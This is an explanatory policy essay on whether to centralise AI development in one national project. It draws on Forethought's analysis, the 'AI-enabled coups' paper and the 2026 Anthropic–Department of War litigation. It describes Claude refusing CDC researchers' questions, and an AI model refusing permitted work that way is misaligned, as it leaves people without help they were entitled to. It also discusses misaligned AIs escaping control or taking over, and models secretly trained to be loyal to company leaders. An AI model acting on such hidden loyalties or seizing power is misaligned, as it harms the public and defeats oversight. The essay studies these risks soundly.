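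Customers also gain from competition, which gives companies what Forethought calls a very strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project would lack this incentive. Critics answer that people could wait a few years for the benefits. Waiting may be acceptable for a better chatbot, but Forethought is more worried that a small group with very capable AI could use those years to gain power over everyone without it.

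Mistakes would also spread less widely, since a medical model that gave wrong doses would affect only its own supplier's customers. Shared methods weaken this advantage as well, because ten models trained in similar ways on similar data may give the same wrong dose.

A single project could copy some of these benefits. It might train the basic model and test its safety, while private companies adapted the model for customers and competed to sell it. The law could forbid the project to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought likes such designs but considers them less reliable than real competition. Suppliers have to keep serving their customers or lose them to rivals, but the project could stop following its rules just by changing a policy, and by then it may be too powerful for anyone to prevent it.

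### One bloc against another

Merging American projects would end most of the racing between them, though teams inside the merged project might still compete for computers and promotion. Forethought doesn't think this gain would be very large, because regulation can restrain private suppliers and some competition improves safety. The race with China might become more or less intense.

The size of the lead matters most. If the United States is six months ahead and combining all its chips saves another four, it could spend up to ten months on safety before China caught up. But China might merge its own projects in response. If that also saved China four months, the lead would be back to six, and if bureaucracy delayed the American project by three months, the lead would be down to three. China might also try harder to steal the models, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced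 chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop, however far ahead it was.

It is uncertain whether merging AI projects would speed up research. The Manhattan Project was fast, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it, so its speed is better evidence for the effects of money and urgency than for those of merging. Some people blame the slow progress of nuclear fusion on governments that put most of their money into one kind of reactor. Others think fusion had to wait for better magnets and materials, whoever ran the research.

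Speed also has a disadvantage that comparisons at a single date leave out. A merged project that reached a dangerous level of ability two years earlier would have two years less to improve its security and safety methods. It would be fairer to compare how well prepared each arrangement would be when it reached the same level of ability.

### Is it worth centralising?

In their analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising into one project would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance, because it would put so much power in so few hands. They think getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen.

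Their guess depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AIs have a less than 10 percent chance of taking over. As a rough illustration, if centralising cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but added 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes were equally bad, it would reduce the overall danger only if the takeover risk were above 12 percent. Centralising would lower a takeover risk of 8 percent by 2 points, which is less than the 3 it adds, but would lower a risk of 20 percent by 5. Critics of the analysis mostly expect AI takeover to be more likely, so they could accept nearly everything else in it and still want one project.

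Other critics say that regulation strict enough to make many projects safe would amount to centralising, because one body would decide who may train which models. Hadshar and Davidson use "centralising" only for a single project that does all the basic training. The distinction is useful because an agency that can forbid training runs can stop every supplier at once, but it doesn't possess the AI they train and can't use it to take power. Amodei's proposed law would work this way. It would give the public much of the benefit of a single decision to stop, provided that the agency understood what it was reviewing and the president did not dictate its decisions.

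### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse his orders, with AI systems that would obey him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, then sell those models to the army and the civil service. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, break into computers and design weapons.

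A merged project would help plotters with all three. It would already work closely with the government, and nobody outside would have an AI good enough to resist it. A hidden loyalty would also be harder to detect. If three independent companies each had a 40 percent chance of finding it in a model they examined, the chance that at least one did would be 78 percent. A single project would have only its own inspectors, who might report to the plotters.

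Having many suppliers in the market is not enough, though, because an army that bought all its AI from one of them could still be subverted by a hidden loyalty in that company's models. More suppliers also means more chief executives who might be tempted to seize power, although each would have fewer resources. The best protection would be for armies and governments to use several suppliers and have the suppliers check each other's models.

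A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person's attempt to seize a country using AIs would make it much easier for misaligned AIs to seize power for themselves. The plotter has to trust his AIs with the seizure and can't easily use people to watch them. People who fear dictators and people who fear AIs sometimes treat the two dangers as alternatives, since only one of them can end up in charge, and if the AIs did hand the country over, that would be some evidence that they did as they were told. But if the commenter is right, the concentration of power that worries Forethought would also increase the risk of an AI takeover, which its critics most want to reduce.

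### Can a private supplier refuse the state?

Having many suppliers would protect people much less if the government could give them all orders. The US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, tested this in a dispute with Anthropic.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit every lawful use of the models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it said Claude was not reliable enough for either. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used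 its models.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its models without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department keep a company's products out of its contracts. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

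Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The judge found no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and noted that the Department had kept negotiating with the company right after the ban. She also said that the Department was free to buy its AI from any supplier it chose.

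In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Department under the other law, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without bad intentions, and that it was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude might limit what the Department could do with it. The majority also concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what it had said in public.

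According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority gave weight to an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Department feared that a similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. That fear is reasonable for any AI that can decline a request. But the incident is fairly weak evidence about Anthropic, because the district court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

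On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

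The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight wars, and this argument would be very strong if Anthropic were the only supplier. But Hegseth told the company that he had many others to choose from. Competition gave the Department a way to leave, as Hanson says it gives every customer, so the Department could have switched suppliers without trying to ruin Anthropic.

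Anthropic's refusal protects the public less than it may seem to, because the Department needs only one supplier to agree, just as a fraudster needs only one lax supplier. Suppliers can delay a government or make it explain itself, but if a use is lawful and some supplier is willing to sell for it, only a change in the law can stop it.

The threat to Anthropic's other business matters more for its independence than the loss of the Department as a customer. A supplier that earned 2 percent of its revenue from the Department and 30 percent from companies that also did defence work could easily afford to lose the 2 percent, but it would think much harder about losing all 32. The August ruling blocked the wider boycott, and according to Mondaq, the surviving order requires contractors to remove Anthropic's products only when Department officials tell them to in writing. Some contractors may drop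 Claude anyway to avoid running one system for defence work and another for everything else.

Other suppliers have reason to be more cautious now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government could use the same power against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the rulings don't show whether he could have forced Anthropic to supply the models. If he could have, a government might control its suppliers closely without merging them.

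Anthropic nevertheless kept its restrictions, stayed in business and won in one of the two courts. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A state project would lack even the partial independence that private suppliers have from the state. In a merged project, no separate company could have refused the contract or sued, and those employees would have been criticising their own employer.

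The table compares many competing suppliers with a merged national project, the version of centralising that has had the most discussion.

| Risk | Many competing suppliers | One merged national project |
|---|---|---|
| Careless haste | Rivals at home push one another to hurry unless the law restrains them | No rivals at home, but perhaps a harder race with China |
| A misaligned AI escapes control | More chances of building one, but safe AIs may help to contain it | Probably fewer chances, but no equally able AI to help |
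| Theft of a model | More targets, some of them poorly guarded | One well-guarded target that attracts stronger attacks |
| A small group seizes power | Harder, because rivals have similar AIs and can expose a plot | Easier, because one group controls the best AI |
| A hidden fault spreads | Affects one supplier's customers, unless suppliers share methods | Affects everyone who uses the project's models |
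| The state misuses AI | A supplier can refuse, but the state can punish it or buy elsewhere | Only staff, courts, legislators and voters can object |
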